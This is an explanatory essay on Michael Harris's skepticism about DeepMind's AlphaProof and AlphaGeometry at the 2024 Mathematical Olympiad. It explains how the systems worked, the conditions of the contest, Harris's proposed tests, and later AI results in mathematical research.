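# Michael Harris on DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad

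## Michael Harris and the 2024 Olympiad result

In July 2024 the AI laboratory Google DeepMind announced that two of its programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems set at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known mathematics contest for school students. Their score would have earned a student a silver medal. AI researchers had come to use the Olympiad as a test of mathematical reasoning, and no program had reached medal level on it before. The mathematician Michael Harris is among those who doubt that it measures what professional mathematicians do.

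Harris is a number theorist at Columbia University and the author of the 2015 book *Mathematics without Apologies*, about what mathematicians do and why they do it. Harris also writes Silicon Reckoner, "an opinionated newsletter about the implications of mechanization of mathematics". Mechanization here means having computers find and check proofs. One post discusses a DeepMind Olympiad system at length, and several later pieces take up the wider subject.

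- **January 2024:** a post about the first AlphaGeometry, the geometry program that DeepMind had just published and tested on past Olympiad problems. The full text survives in a copy, PicoBlog's *Is AlphaGeometry a dead end?*
- **March 2025:** "Mechanization of mathematics: who decides?", the slides of a conference talk.
- **April to July 2025:** "My benchmark, first two questions" and "My benchmark: the full list", in which Harris turns to benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. "More thoughts on benchmarks" followed soon after.
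- **June 2026:** Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Harris's essay on the race among AI companies to mechanise mathematics. A column with Harris, Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, appeared shortly afterwards.

Harris's January 2024 post came six months before the silver-medal result and is about a different program from AlphaProof. The "AlphaGeometry 2.0" he mentions is an imagined successor, not the AlphaGeometry 2 that DeepMind later built. The post's arguments apply to the July result only as far as the two cases are alike, which depends on what the programs did that summer and under what conditions.

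### The contest and the score

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) began in 1959. Each country sends up to six students who have not yet started university. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, with marks given for partial progress. The problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The 2024 contest took place in Bath, England. The Chinese student Haojia Shi came first with a perfect score, according to Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024). The 609 contestants won 58 gold, 123 silver and 145 bronze medals, according to a New York Times report reproduced by Readwise.

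Google DeepMind's announcement of 25 July, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), reported that the programs scored 28 points out of 42. The threshold for gold was 29, so a single point on either of the unsolved problems would have been enough.

| Problem | Field | Solved by | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
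| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | – | – | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | – | – | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |

These problems varied widely in difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, problems 1 and 4 might usually be routine for a competent mathematics undergraduate, while 3 and 6 sometimes defeat professionals. The 2024 geometry problem fits this pattern, as 393 of the 609 students solved it, according to the American Mathematical Society column *Tony's Take July 2024*. Problem 6 was the hardest that year. Some reports say six students solved it, but DeepMind's announcement and its later scientific paper both give five.

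Two outside mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the four solutions by the Olympiad's rules and gave each full marks. Gowers, of Cambridge, holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Myers chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems. Both are former Olympiad gold medallists.

### How AlphaProof works

AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry and uses its own method. AlphaProof is more general. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) made AlphaProof's method public in *Nature* in November 2025. The version DeepMind ran on the Olympiad problems dates from July 2024 and used a method similar to the one the paper describes.

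AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a computer language for mathematics in which a program checks every step. Someone proving a theorem in Lean starts from a formal statement and types short commands, called tactics, that change what remains to be proved. For example, to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", they can use one tactic to assume "P and Q" and another to split the goal into Q and P, which both follow immediately from the assumption. After each tactic, Lean displays the available facts and the remaining goals. Once no goals remain, its core program checks the whole proof. This check rejects false steps, including plausible ones that a reader might miss if a language model wrote the proof in ordinary prose.

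DeepMind turned this process into a game for one player. The position on the board is Lean's display of facts and goals, a move is a tactic, and the game ends with a complete proof or when time runs out. The program loses one point for every tactic, so short proofs score better than long ones. When a tactic splits the goal into several parts, only the longest branch counts. If one part takes four more steps and the other nine, the program loses nine more points, not thirteen. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule because it rewards splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

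The player combines a neural network with a search. The network, with 3 billion parameters, takes in the current position and produces a list of promising tactics, along with an estimate of how many steps remain. The search then builds a tree of possible continuations. At each position it picks the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (n + 1)

Here Q is closer to 1 when fewer steps seem to remain after the tactic, and P comes from the probability the network assigns to the tactic. N is the number of times the search has tried any tactic from this position, n is the number of times it has tried this one, and c is a weight that grows slowly with N. Early on, the formula favours the network's suggestions. As N grows, tactics with a small n rise in the ranking, which keeps the search from working only on one line that looks promising but cannot succeed.

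The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of computer code and mathematical text, then on some 300,000 examples of single proof steps from Mathlib, the public library of mathematics that people have written in Lean. Most of its ability came from the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. DeepMind modeled this stage on AlphaZero, its program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. But a chess game always starts from the same position, whereas a prover needs a new statement each time, and people had written very few Olympiad-style problems in Lean. DeepMind therefore adapted its language model Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The team translated each problem several ways and repeated the process as the translator improved, producing around 80 million formal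 statements.

Many of these translations were wrong. Shortly before the contest, the translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems on its first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. These errors hardly mattered for training, because AlphaProof had to prove or disprove each statement, and a mistranslated statement is still either true or false. Only the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted were used to train the network further.

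The hardest problems go through a further stage, which took up most of the three days in July 2024. Gemini and some simpler programs generate hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations, possible intermediate steps and analogous statements. AlphaProof then repeats its training on these variants and the original problem until it finds a proof of the original. Hubert and colleagues compare this to the mathematician George Pólya's advice that students stuck on a problem should try a related one first.

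On a set of 258 past Olympiad problems, none of them in geometry, AlphaProof solved 43.7% by search alone, using an average of 12 hours per problem on one of Google's AI chips. Training on variants raised this to 58.3%, at an average of 500 chip-days per problem. Results varied widely by field, with 75.7% solved in number theory, 72.6% in algebra and 20.3% in combinatorics. Given the low rate in combinatorics, the two zeros on the 2024 paper were about what one would have predicted.

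AlphaProof's proofs look like nothing a student would write. On the day of the announcement, Eric Wieser (2024), a member of the DeepMind team, presented them to other Lean users in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*. One of these users, Floris van Doorn, noticed that the proof for problem 2 opens with an induction on the number 12. Induction proves a statement for every whole number by establishing a base case and then a step from each number to the next, so applying it to a fixed number achieves nothing. AlphaProof did the entire proof inside the base case, and the remaining step was trivial. The penalty of one point per tactic evidently does not remove such detours, since the search stops at the first proof it finds. Kim Morrison, another Lean user, took the odd style as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more by playing against Lean than by reading human proofs.

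### How the conditions differed from the students'

The most obvious difference is time. DeepMind announced that the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. Hubert and colleagues specify that each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days. Within the students' time limit, the systems would have finished only the geometry proof, for seven points. AlphaProof's solving times also did not match how difficult the problems are for students, since problem 1, usually among the easiest, took about as long as problem 6.

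Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a project to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, congratulated the team in Wieser's discussion but asked whether anyone can claim a silver medal after spending three days on a problem. Gowers agreed, in a comment quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI solved four out of six problems*, that students with that much time "would undoubtedly have scored higher". He added that the result was still well beyond earlier theorem provers, and that the times would probably come down. They had come down by 2025, when experimental systems from DeepMind and OpenAI, working in ordinary language, each solved five of the six problems within the time limit, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. The objection about time is therefore sound for the 2024 medal but does not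 apply to the 2025 results.

The other difference is that people translated the problems. As soon as the exam was released, experts wrote the five non-geometry problems in Lean by hand. Gowers and Myers had told DeepMind that they mainly cared whether the system could solve the formal statements, not whether it could translate the problems, and Hubert and colleagues liken the arrangement to giving contestants the exam in their own language. That comparison is a little generous, because translating a problem into Lean removes every ambiguity and can take real work, whereas a student who reads it in French still faces the same puzzle. Problem 5, for example, is about a snail called Turbo who must cross a board of hidden monsters in as few attempts as possible (IMO, 2024), and the experts failed to get it into Lean within the first day.

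The human help probably made no difference to the score on the three problems that AlphaProof solved, though. In a side experiment, DeepMind ran its automatic translator on the same exam, and it correctly translated all three (problems 1, 2 and 6). Its success rate on such problems was 60%, so relying on it in the contest would have been risky.

### Where the answers came from

A more serious suspicion was that DeepMind had given AlphaProof the answers. Problems 1, 2 and 6 all ask the contestant to find something before proving it, and knowing what to prove is a large part of such a problem. Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. The answer is the even integers. The Lean statements that DeepMind published with the proofs already contain the answers, so a reader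 could easily conclude that the people who wrote the statements had put them there. Readers on the forum LessWrong argued about this under *AI achieves silver medal standard*, and one guessed that the translators had left a gap in the statement for the program to fill.

Wieser confirmed the guess when van Doorn asked whether the statement given to AlphaProof had a blank where the answer goes. Wieser added that the team had taken precautions against filling the blank with an expression of the wrong type. Buzzard called the version with the blank "hard mode" and said that otherwise he "would have been ripping the claim to shreds".

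AlphaProof had help finding the answers, although DeepMind's announcement credits it with determining them. Hubert and colleagues explain that the public version of Gemini, which could also run short computer programs, generated 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. This eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2. Wrong candidates can be easy to disprove. For example, the candidate "all integers" for problem 1 fails because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2.

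On problem 6 the same filter caught only 7%. The problem concerns a certain class of functions f on the rational numbers, and asks for the smallest c such that f(r) + f(−r) never takes more than c different values. The correct answer is 2. Refuting the candidate 3 requires proving that there are never more than two values, which is the hard half of the problem. Ten minutes of search was not enough to prove this, so most of the wrong answers to the hardest question on the paper went on to full proof attempts.

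Gemini's candidates also included the right answer to problem 5, about the snail. AlphaProof found no proof of it and earned no points on the problem.

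## What AlphaGeometry was given and what it worked out

When DeepMind announced the first AlphaGeometry in January 2024, it advertised a growing ability to "discover and verify new knowledge", and Harris expected some surprising insight into geometry. He was disappointed that the new knowledge lay within ordinary Euclidean geometry. He still assumed, as he explains in a post reproduced by PicoBlog, that a program trained on a billion random diagrams would have found the standard constructions of a year-long school course for itself. But DeepMind's paper contained a table of them. Harris's technical objection is that the system "cheats", because the table puts "heavy-handed hints" into the training data.

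Harris was contrasting AlphaGeometry with AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that was given only the rules of Go and reached superhuman strength after playing 4.9 million games against itself. AlphaGeometry needed 100 million examples to match a top school student, even though its makers had supplied the available actions. Harris guessed that it would need many orders of magnitude more examples to find each of those actions on its own. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the table does.

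### Training on random diagrams

AlphaGeometry has two parts. A symbolic engine derives facts about a figure by fixed rules, and a language model suggests auxiliary constructions, which are points, lines or circles added to make a proof possible. Very few geometry proofs existed in a form a computer could read, so DeepMind generated its own. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the method.

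First, a program builds a random figure by picking constructions from the table, all with equal probability, and adding them one at a time. It might start with a triangle, then add the midpoint of a side, then a circle through three of the points. DeepMind made nearly a billion such figures. The symbolic engine then derives everything it can from each one. One part of the engine applies geometric rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does this one". The other does algebra, turning equalities between angles, lengths or ratios into linear equations and solving them together. (Taking logarithms makes equations between ratios linear, so AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH.) The two parts alternate until no new facts appear.

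Every derived fact is a small theorem. The program traces each one back through the derivation to find the premises it needs, some of which may concern points that don't appear in the theorem. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with the school theorem that the three altitudes of a triangle meet at one point. If H is the point where the altitudes from B and C cross, the theorem is that HA is perpendicular to BC. The proof uses two more points, D and E, that aren't needed to state the theorem. The program therefore moves D and E from the problem into the proof as an auxiliary construction. It also reruns the engine with such points left out, to remove any that the proof doesn't need.

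In 72 hours on 100,000 processors, DeepMind generated about 500 million proofs. Removing duplicates left 100 million, of which nine million had at least one added construction. DeepMind trained a small language model, with 151 million parameters, first on all 100 million proofs and then on only the nine million with added constructions.

On a new problem the two parts take turns. Suppose the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC with AB = AC. The engine derives what it can and gets stuck. The language model then adds one point, the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have matching sides, so the engine can conclude that they are congruent and that the two angles are equal. On harder problems this loop can run 16 times, with 512 alternative sequences of constructions under consideration. *A Look into AlphaGeometry* (Crisostomo, 2025) describes the model's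 contribution as closer to pattern matching than to geometric reasoning, which is why the program has to try so many of its suggestions.

### Rules of the game or hints?

DeepMind used the table to draw the random figures, and people use the same vocabulary to translate problems for the program. In that respect the table resembles the rules of Go, which define the legal moves without identifying the good ones. The table doesn't include the fact that a midpoint helps with isosceles triangles. The model had to learn that from its examples, none of which came from a human problem or proof.

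Some entries contain more than a legal move, though. Sicca, Xia and colleagues rebuilt AlphaGeometry's engine in *Newclid* (2024), and the documentation for their version, LMCRC's *Definitions*, lists the facts that each construction adds to a figure. Placing a point on a line adds only the fact that the three points are collinear. Placing the orthocentre, the point where the altitudes meet, adds three facts, one for each altitude. Two would be enough to fix the point, and the third is the altitude theorem, which the engine gets without having to prove it whenever a person or program picks that entry. The incentre comes with all three angle bisectors and the centroid with all three medians. Another entry trisects an angle, which ruler and compass cannot do in general. LMCRC also traces two entries to single problems in a larger set of 231 on which DeepMind tested the program.

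The best evidence for Harris's view is in DeepMind's own paper. The engine derived several known theorems from the random figures, and Trinh and colleagues attribute this to "composite actions" in the table, such as taking a centroid, which by chance reproduced the premises of those theorems. They describe their method as exploration "from scratch" and without human demonstrations. It did use no human demonstrations, but "from scratch" is generous, since people had long before chosen which points of a triangle to name. DeepMind printed the table in its paper, so "cheats" seems too strong, but Harris is right that AlphaGeometry started with much more than AlphaGo Zero did.

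His argument from the number of examples is weaker. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of its 30 test problems when trained on all the data, and still solved 21 when trained on a fifth of it. The figure of 100 million examples is therefore a poor guide to how much training data the program needed, and an even poorer one to how much it would need without the table.

### The scores

The 30 test problems came from Olympiads held since 2000. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later compared both systems with human medallists on these problems and on a wider set of 50 covering all the Olympiad geometry from 2000 to 2024.

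| Solver | 30 problems | 50 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic engine alone (first version) | 14 | 14 |
| Engine with hand-written heuristics | 18 | – |
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 | 33.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 | 42 |

The human averages are approximate. A student who earns four marks out of seven counts as having solved 0.57 of a problem, while a program gets either full credit or none.

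The choice of problems affects the first AlphaGeometry's ranking more than the scoring does. The set of 30 contains only problems that could be stated in the system's language. It ranks just below an average gold medallist on that set but just below an average bronze medallist on the set of 50, mostly because it could not attempt problems that its language could not state.

AlphaGeometry 2 closed that gap partly because DeepMind gave it more to start with. Its language can express 88% of the Olympiad geometry problems, up from 66%, and covers moving points and sums of angles or lengths. Its engine runs over 300 times faster. DeepMind used the same method as before to generate training data, this time producing about 300 million theorems from larger random figures. It trained the language models in one phase instead of two and started some of them from versions of Gemini already trained on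 mathematics. Harris had imagined a successor without the built-in table of constructions, but DeepMind gave AlphaGeometry 2 a richer vocabulary.

On the 30 problems, the language model raised the engine's score from 14 to 25, while hand-written heuristics raised it only to 18. On the larger set of 231, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7%, not far above the 92.2% solved by the engine with heuristics. For this reason, Sicca and colleagues chose to work on the engine. Older methods also turned out stronger than DeepMind had reported. Wu's method, an algebraic technique from the 1970s that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations, solved ten of the 30 in DeepMind's comparison. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, combined it with other symbolic methods and solved 21 without a language model.

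*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports the most awkward result for DeepMind. Adding auxiliary points at random solved 25 of the 30 problems, the same number as AlphaGeometry, and adding them by simple heuristics solved 28. The test used a different program, so the comparison may not be exact. But the result suggests a harsher conclusion than Harris's complaint that people had supplied the constructions. At least on these problems, a good engine seems to need little learned skill in choosing among constructions.

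Problem 4 of the 2024 Olympiad asks for a proof that two angles in a complicated figure add up to 180°. One of the angles involves two midpoints and the incentre I of a triangle ABC, which are usually hard to use together, and students would typically turn to trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 found a short proof by adding one point, E, the foot of the perpendicular from A to the line BI. This produces pairs of similar triangles that connect the two angles, and the rest is routine. Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts see "superhuman creativity" in many such solutions. People had already included this type of construction, "foot", in the first system's table, and the program worked out where to use it.

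### The Euler characteristic test

Harris proposed a test that would settle the matter for him. A future "AlphaGeometry 2.0" would start with only the axioms of geometry, without the table, and make its own constructions with no time limit. The test would be whether it rediscovers the Euler characteristic.

Anyone can compute the Euler characteristic of a figure made of polygons by counting. It equals V − E + F, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of polygons. A square with one diagonal has four corners, five edges and two triangles, and 4 − 5 + 2 = 1. Dividing the polygons with more lines does not change the result. If a new line splits one of the triangles in two from a corner to the opposite side, it adds one corner, two edges and one polygon, and 5 − 7 + 3 is again 1.

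A hole does change the total. If a small triangle sits inside a large one, with each inner corner joined to the matching outer corner and the middle left empty, the figure has six corners, nine edges and three four-sided polygons, so V − E + F = 6 − 9 + 3 = 0. Filling in the middle adds one polygon and brings the total back to 1. In general, V − E + F = 1 − g, where g is the number of holes. Harris finds it eerie that counting a figure's parts can detect its holes, since no single corner, edge or polygon has a hole in it.

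Harris stresses that Euler discovered this property and leaves open whether Euler proved it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made the long series of flawed proofs famous, and Harris recommends his account to anyone who confuses understanding with reasoning. Before there was anything to prove, someone had to think of counting vertices, edges and faces and combining the counts in this way. Attempts to prove the property then changed the question. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Euler conjectured in 1758 that V − E + F = 2 for every solid with flat faces. (The total is 2 because the surface of a solid has one more face than the flat figure made by removing a face and spreading out the others.) Solids shaped like a picture frame refuted this, and mathematicians had to work out what a hole is before they could repair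 the statement.

AlphaGeometry skips this stage. At test time people give it the statement to prove, and in training it derives millions of statements with no measure of which ones are interesting. It came closest to a discovery on a problem from 2004, where it found that a point described as a midpoint did not have to be one. The result is a more general theorem, but it came from dropping a condition in a statement that people had written.

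AlphaGeometry could not have passed Harris's test because its language is too limited. The first version has nine kinds of statement: equal lengths, perpendicular lines, parallel lines, points on a common line, points on a common circle, equal angles, equal ratios, and a fixed value for an angle or a ratio. None of them can be used to count edges or polygons. Sicca and colleagues found that the program could not even use Pythagoras' theorem or work out the third angle of a triangle from the other two. AlphaGeometry 2 can handle more numerical questions but still cannot state a theorem about a figure with an arbitrary number of points, which Euler's formula requires. In *AlphaGeometry2*, the AI critic Gary Marcus notes that the system "cannot even express" many school-level problems. AlphaProof had a similar limitation in 2024. According to Hubert and colleagues, Lean's library lacked notions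 such as the incircle, so DeepMind left pure geometry to AlphaGeometry 2.

More training would therefore not have helped, and a failure would have revealed nothing about how well the program learns. Harris could answer that he wants to see the program invent new vocabulary. That is reasonable to want from a mathematician, but it goes well beyond the standard his post began with. AlphaGo Zero learned to win at Go from the rules alone, without inventing a new concept outside the game.

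Aggarwal and colleagues came across Harris's challenge while writing up a very similar experiment. In their system, one agent fits formulas to data about surfaces such as spheres and rings, a second tries to make this harder by changing which surfaces the data comes from, and a prover checks the results. With every part running, about 2.5% of the system's statements contained V − E + F and 5.7% contained a measure of holes. The formula-fitting part alone produced neither in 750 statements. One proved statement amounts to the claim that if V − E + F equals the number of enclosed cavities, then there are as many separate pieces as independent loops. For a sphere next to a ring, for example, V − E + F is 2, and there are two cavities, two pieces and two loops.

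Aggarwal and colleagues consider that their experiment "essentially fulfils" Harris's challenge. It meets only part of the challenge, because Harris asked for a program that starts from axioms and makes its own constructions. Their program received each surface as a pair of matrices, whose dimensions are the numbers of corners, edges and triangles. It also received the ranks and nullities of the matrices, which are standard quantities from linear algebra, and subtracting one of these from another gives the measure of holes. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that representing shapes this way was itself a historical breakthrough, and that their experiment may not fully control for it.

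## Whether Olympiad problems measure the ability to do research

In January 2024, Harris also raised a broader objection, which would apply even if AlphaGeometry had worked out every construction itself. He doubted that solving Olympiad problems leads to anything else. According to the post that PicoBlog reproduces, the contest's main purpose is to interest students in mathematics and give medallists a credential for getting into a top university, and a program needs neither. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, raised hopes of new medicines, and professional Go players now study AlphaGo's moves, but Harris asked what AlphaGeometry would change.

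Harris relied on Michael Barany, a historian of mathematics at the University of Edinburgh, for his account of how contests differ from research. Barany had told the New York Times that the Olympiad tests something "very different from what creative mathematics looks like" for most mathematicians. Harris concluded that nobody had given a reason to believe AlphaGeometry was a step towards "anything but itself".

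The contest's purpose is weak evidence here, since a test can predict things its designers never had in mind. Barany's point is stronger. An Olympiad contestant gets a question chosen by a committee, knows that it has a fairly short solution, and has an average of an hour and a half to find it. A researcher has to choose the question, may spend years on it, and may never find out whether it has an answer within reach. Still, the two tasks can draw on the same talent. Gowers and Terence Tao, who both hold Fields Medals, won Olympiad gold as students. For programs, a link between Olympiad success and research ability needs separate evidence.

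### What Harris would rather test

In his own tests, Harris looks for ideas more than answers. The Euler characteristic test is one example, and another dates from 2021, when Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* took up a challenge from Jean-Michel Kantor, a colleague in Paris. Kantor believed that AI would never come up with the Poincaré conjecture on its own, even as a question. The conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved a century after Poincaré posed it, concerns finite three-dimensional spaces without edges. Roughly, if every loop in such a space can shrink to a point, the space is a stretched version of the three-dimensional sphere.

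Harris turned Kantor's claim that a computer could never come up with the Poincaré conjecture into a question. Poincaré had started from surfaces, which mathematicians can classify by their number of holes. In 1892 he asked whether similar counts would classify spaces of higher dimension, but he found two different spaces with the same counts. Serious errors in his later papers helped lead him to better questions. A program that proves a conjecture it has been given does none of the work of formulating it.

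Harris began publishing a benchmark in April 2025 and released the full list on 26 July, days after AI companies had announced gold-level Olympiad scores. By June 2026 he was complaining in Boston Review that every benchmark so far proposed for mathematical reasoning consists of "context-specific problems". The mathematician Emily Riehl has proposed a series of benchmarks because she thinks no single test can capture what it means to do mathematics.

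### From Go to mathematics

People who expect AI to master mathematics often cite its record in games. In his Boston Review essay, Harris presents this reasoning as a syllogism that has been circulating among mathematicians: people said AI could never solve Go, but AlphaZero solved it; Go is a game, and so is mathematics; therefore AI will solve mathematics.

Harris puts the argument into symbols to show its form, with G for Go, M for mathematics and Γ for the set of games. The premises are that some AI solves G and that G and M both belong to Γ. The conclusion, that some AI solves M, doesn't follow, because no premise establishes that what is true of one game is true of the others. The same reasoning would imply that, since a simple program can play noughts and crosses perfectly, a simple program can also play chess perfectly. Harris also doubts that mathematics is a game.

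He is right about the logic, but the better case for moving from Go to mathematics is about method. AlphaZero's training works when a program can try moves and get a reliable signal of whether it has won. Lean gives a theorem prover that signal, and AlphaProof was a direct test of whether the training would carry over. It did in algebra and number theory, though much less well in combinatorics. But the comparison partly fails, because the rules of Go define what counts as winning, while Lean can check that a proof is correct but not that the theorem was worth proving. Success at Go was therefore some reason to expect programs that prove theorems, but a much weaker reason to expect them to choose good ones.

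### How the 2024 proofs looked to mathematicians

Gowers, who marked the 2024 solutions, was more hopeful than Harris. In a comment that Google DeepMind published with its announcement, he called it "very impressive" that a program could come up with a "non-obvious construction". Scientific American reported his argument that the methods were not limited to Olympiads. He also argued that mathematicians might soon have a program that could answer a wide range of their questions, but he thought it was "hard to say" whether mathematicians were close to being redundant.

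A review of AlphaProof's solutions on the blog Lemmata, written before the 2025 contest, was less favorable. Problem 2 illustrates what a contest "trick" is. The task is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same for all large n. The only answer is a = b = 1.

The trick is to look at remainders on division by ab + 1. This number shares no factor with a or b, so Euler's theorem gives an exponent k for which aᵏ and bᵏ both leave remainder 1. If n is one less than a multiple of k, then a · aⁿ leaves remainder 1. The product a · (−b) also leaves remainder 1, because ab leaves remainder −1. Hence aⁿ and −b leave the same remainder, and ab + 1 divides aⁿ + b. By symmetry it also divides bⁿ + a.

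This happens for infinitely many n, so ab + 1 must divide the value the greatest common divisor settles at. When n is a multiple of k, the two numbers leave the same remainders as b + 1 and a + 1 when divided by ab + 1. So ab + 1 divides both b + 1 and a + 1, which is possible only if a and b are both 1.

AlphaProof found essentially this argument. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small general-purpose language model from early 2025, failed at the problem unaided but solved it once Lemmata suggested working with ab + 1. On problem 6, the hardest of the year, human solvers typically establish general facts about the function and build on them. AlphaProof instead went through a very long list of cases, and Lemmata called the result "a complete grind". AlphaProof made no progress on problem 5, about the snail, which requires almost no background knowledge but seemed to need the most creativity.

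These findings fit Harris's view fairly well. AlphaProof did best where standard techniques and persistence were enough. But research also has plenty of work like that, so a program could be useful to mathematicians, as Gowers hoped, without being creative in Barany's sense.

### What the gold-level scores revealed

The OpenAI and DeepMind models that reached gold level in July 2025, each with 35 points out of 42, were general language models. OpenAI's Alexander Wei stressed that the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology", in a statement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. This weakened one of Harris's points, since what these models had learned evidently applied to more than one kind of problem.

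The scores were a surprisingly uninformative measure of progress, though. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compared the problems using difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that both models solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth, which neither solved, was rated 50. The year before, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. The medal had gone from silver to gold even though the hardest problem solved was easier, and the 2025 exam could not show whether the new models had caught up with AlphaProof.

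The five solutions also revealed little new ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, could solve the problem rated 25 given several attempts. Problem 1 has a short solution that uses the fact that one of the lines must run along a side of a triangle, which reduces every larger case to a small one. The experimental models reached the same conclusion through paragraphs of algebra. Epoch AI considered reliability the real achievement, since each model got only one submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

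Many mathematicians drew a conclusion close to Harris's. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto pointed out, in a comment quoted by Willison, that research takes months or years. Litt answered "Obviously not" to the question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was clearly on the horizon, but he allowed that some of the obstacles might soon disappear.

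### From contests to research

In January 2026 Litt still put the best models at "about the level of a contest problem", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. The evidence began to change the next month with First Proof, a test of ten questions from mathematicians' own research whose answers they had not yet published. DeepMind's research system Aletheia solved six of them. Harris disputes how much of this the system did alone, and Boston Review reports First Proof's complaint that DeepMind's submission involved "undisclosed human guidance". On a second batch of ten problems later that year, the best model got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

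In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane grows only barely faster than n. Harris thought the press had exaggerated the importance of this result because of Erdős's name, and that a theorem Aletheia had proved in March was arguably more interesting. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* treats the disproof as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research, but adds that a few impressive successes don't show how often the systems fail.

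On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis implies that the prime numbers are, in a certain sense, spread as randomly as possible. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers and confirmed it the next day. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37", after the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that astonished Go players. The proof supports the syllogism's conclusion more than it supports the reasoning behind it.

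Harris did not predict that AI would fail, so all this does not count against him. It was Kantor who said "never" in 2021. In the June 2026 essay, Harris expects new announcements every month and admits that much of his first draft is already out of date. He does call the industry's vision of "mathematics without mathematicians" logically absurd in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (Silicon Reckoner, summer 2026). But his reason is that mathematics is a human practice, which is a claim about what mathematics is, not about which theorems a machine can prove.

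Harris did claim in 2024 that contest success gave no reason to expect more. That now looks too strong. Programs reached medal level at the Olympiad in 2024 and were settling major conjectures less than two years later. Anyone who took the contest as an early sign of further progress was right, but the scores were a poor guide to when it would come. Litt followed the field closely, and his estimate of January 2026 was still out of date by May.

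### Whether AlphaGeometry led anywhere

The known history gives some support to Harris's remark that AlphaGeometry was a step towards nothing but itself. As Willison notes, DeepMind's gold-level score in 2025 came from a single language model using no tools, which means it did not use AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine. The use of AI in research also had separate roots. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), by 2024 mathematicians were already using AI to search for objects with measurable properties, such as large sets of grid points with no isosceles triangle among them.

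AlphaProof has more in common with later models, some of which may derive from it. One of Harris's posts quotes Claude describing current models as "AlphaZero-style practice layered on top of a linguistic prior". This means that a model first learns from text and then trains by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek has publicly described such training. AlphaProof also combined learning from text with reinforcement learning, but it searched through Lean tactics one at a time, whereas the gold-level models of 2025 wrote whole proofs in prose.

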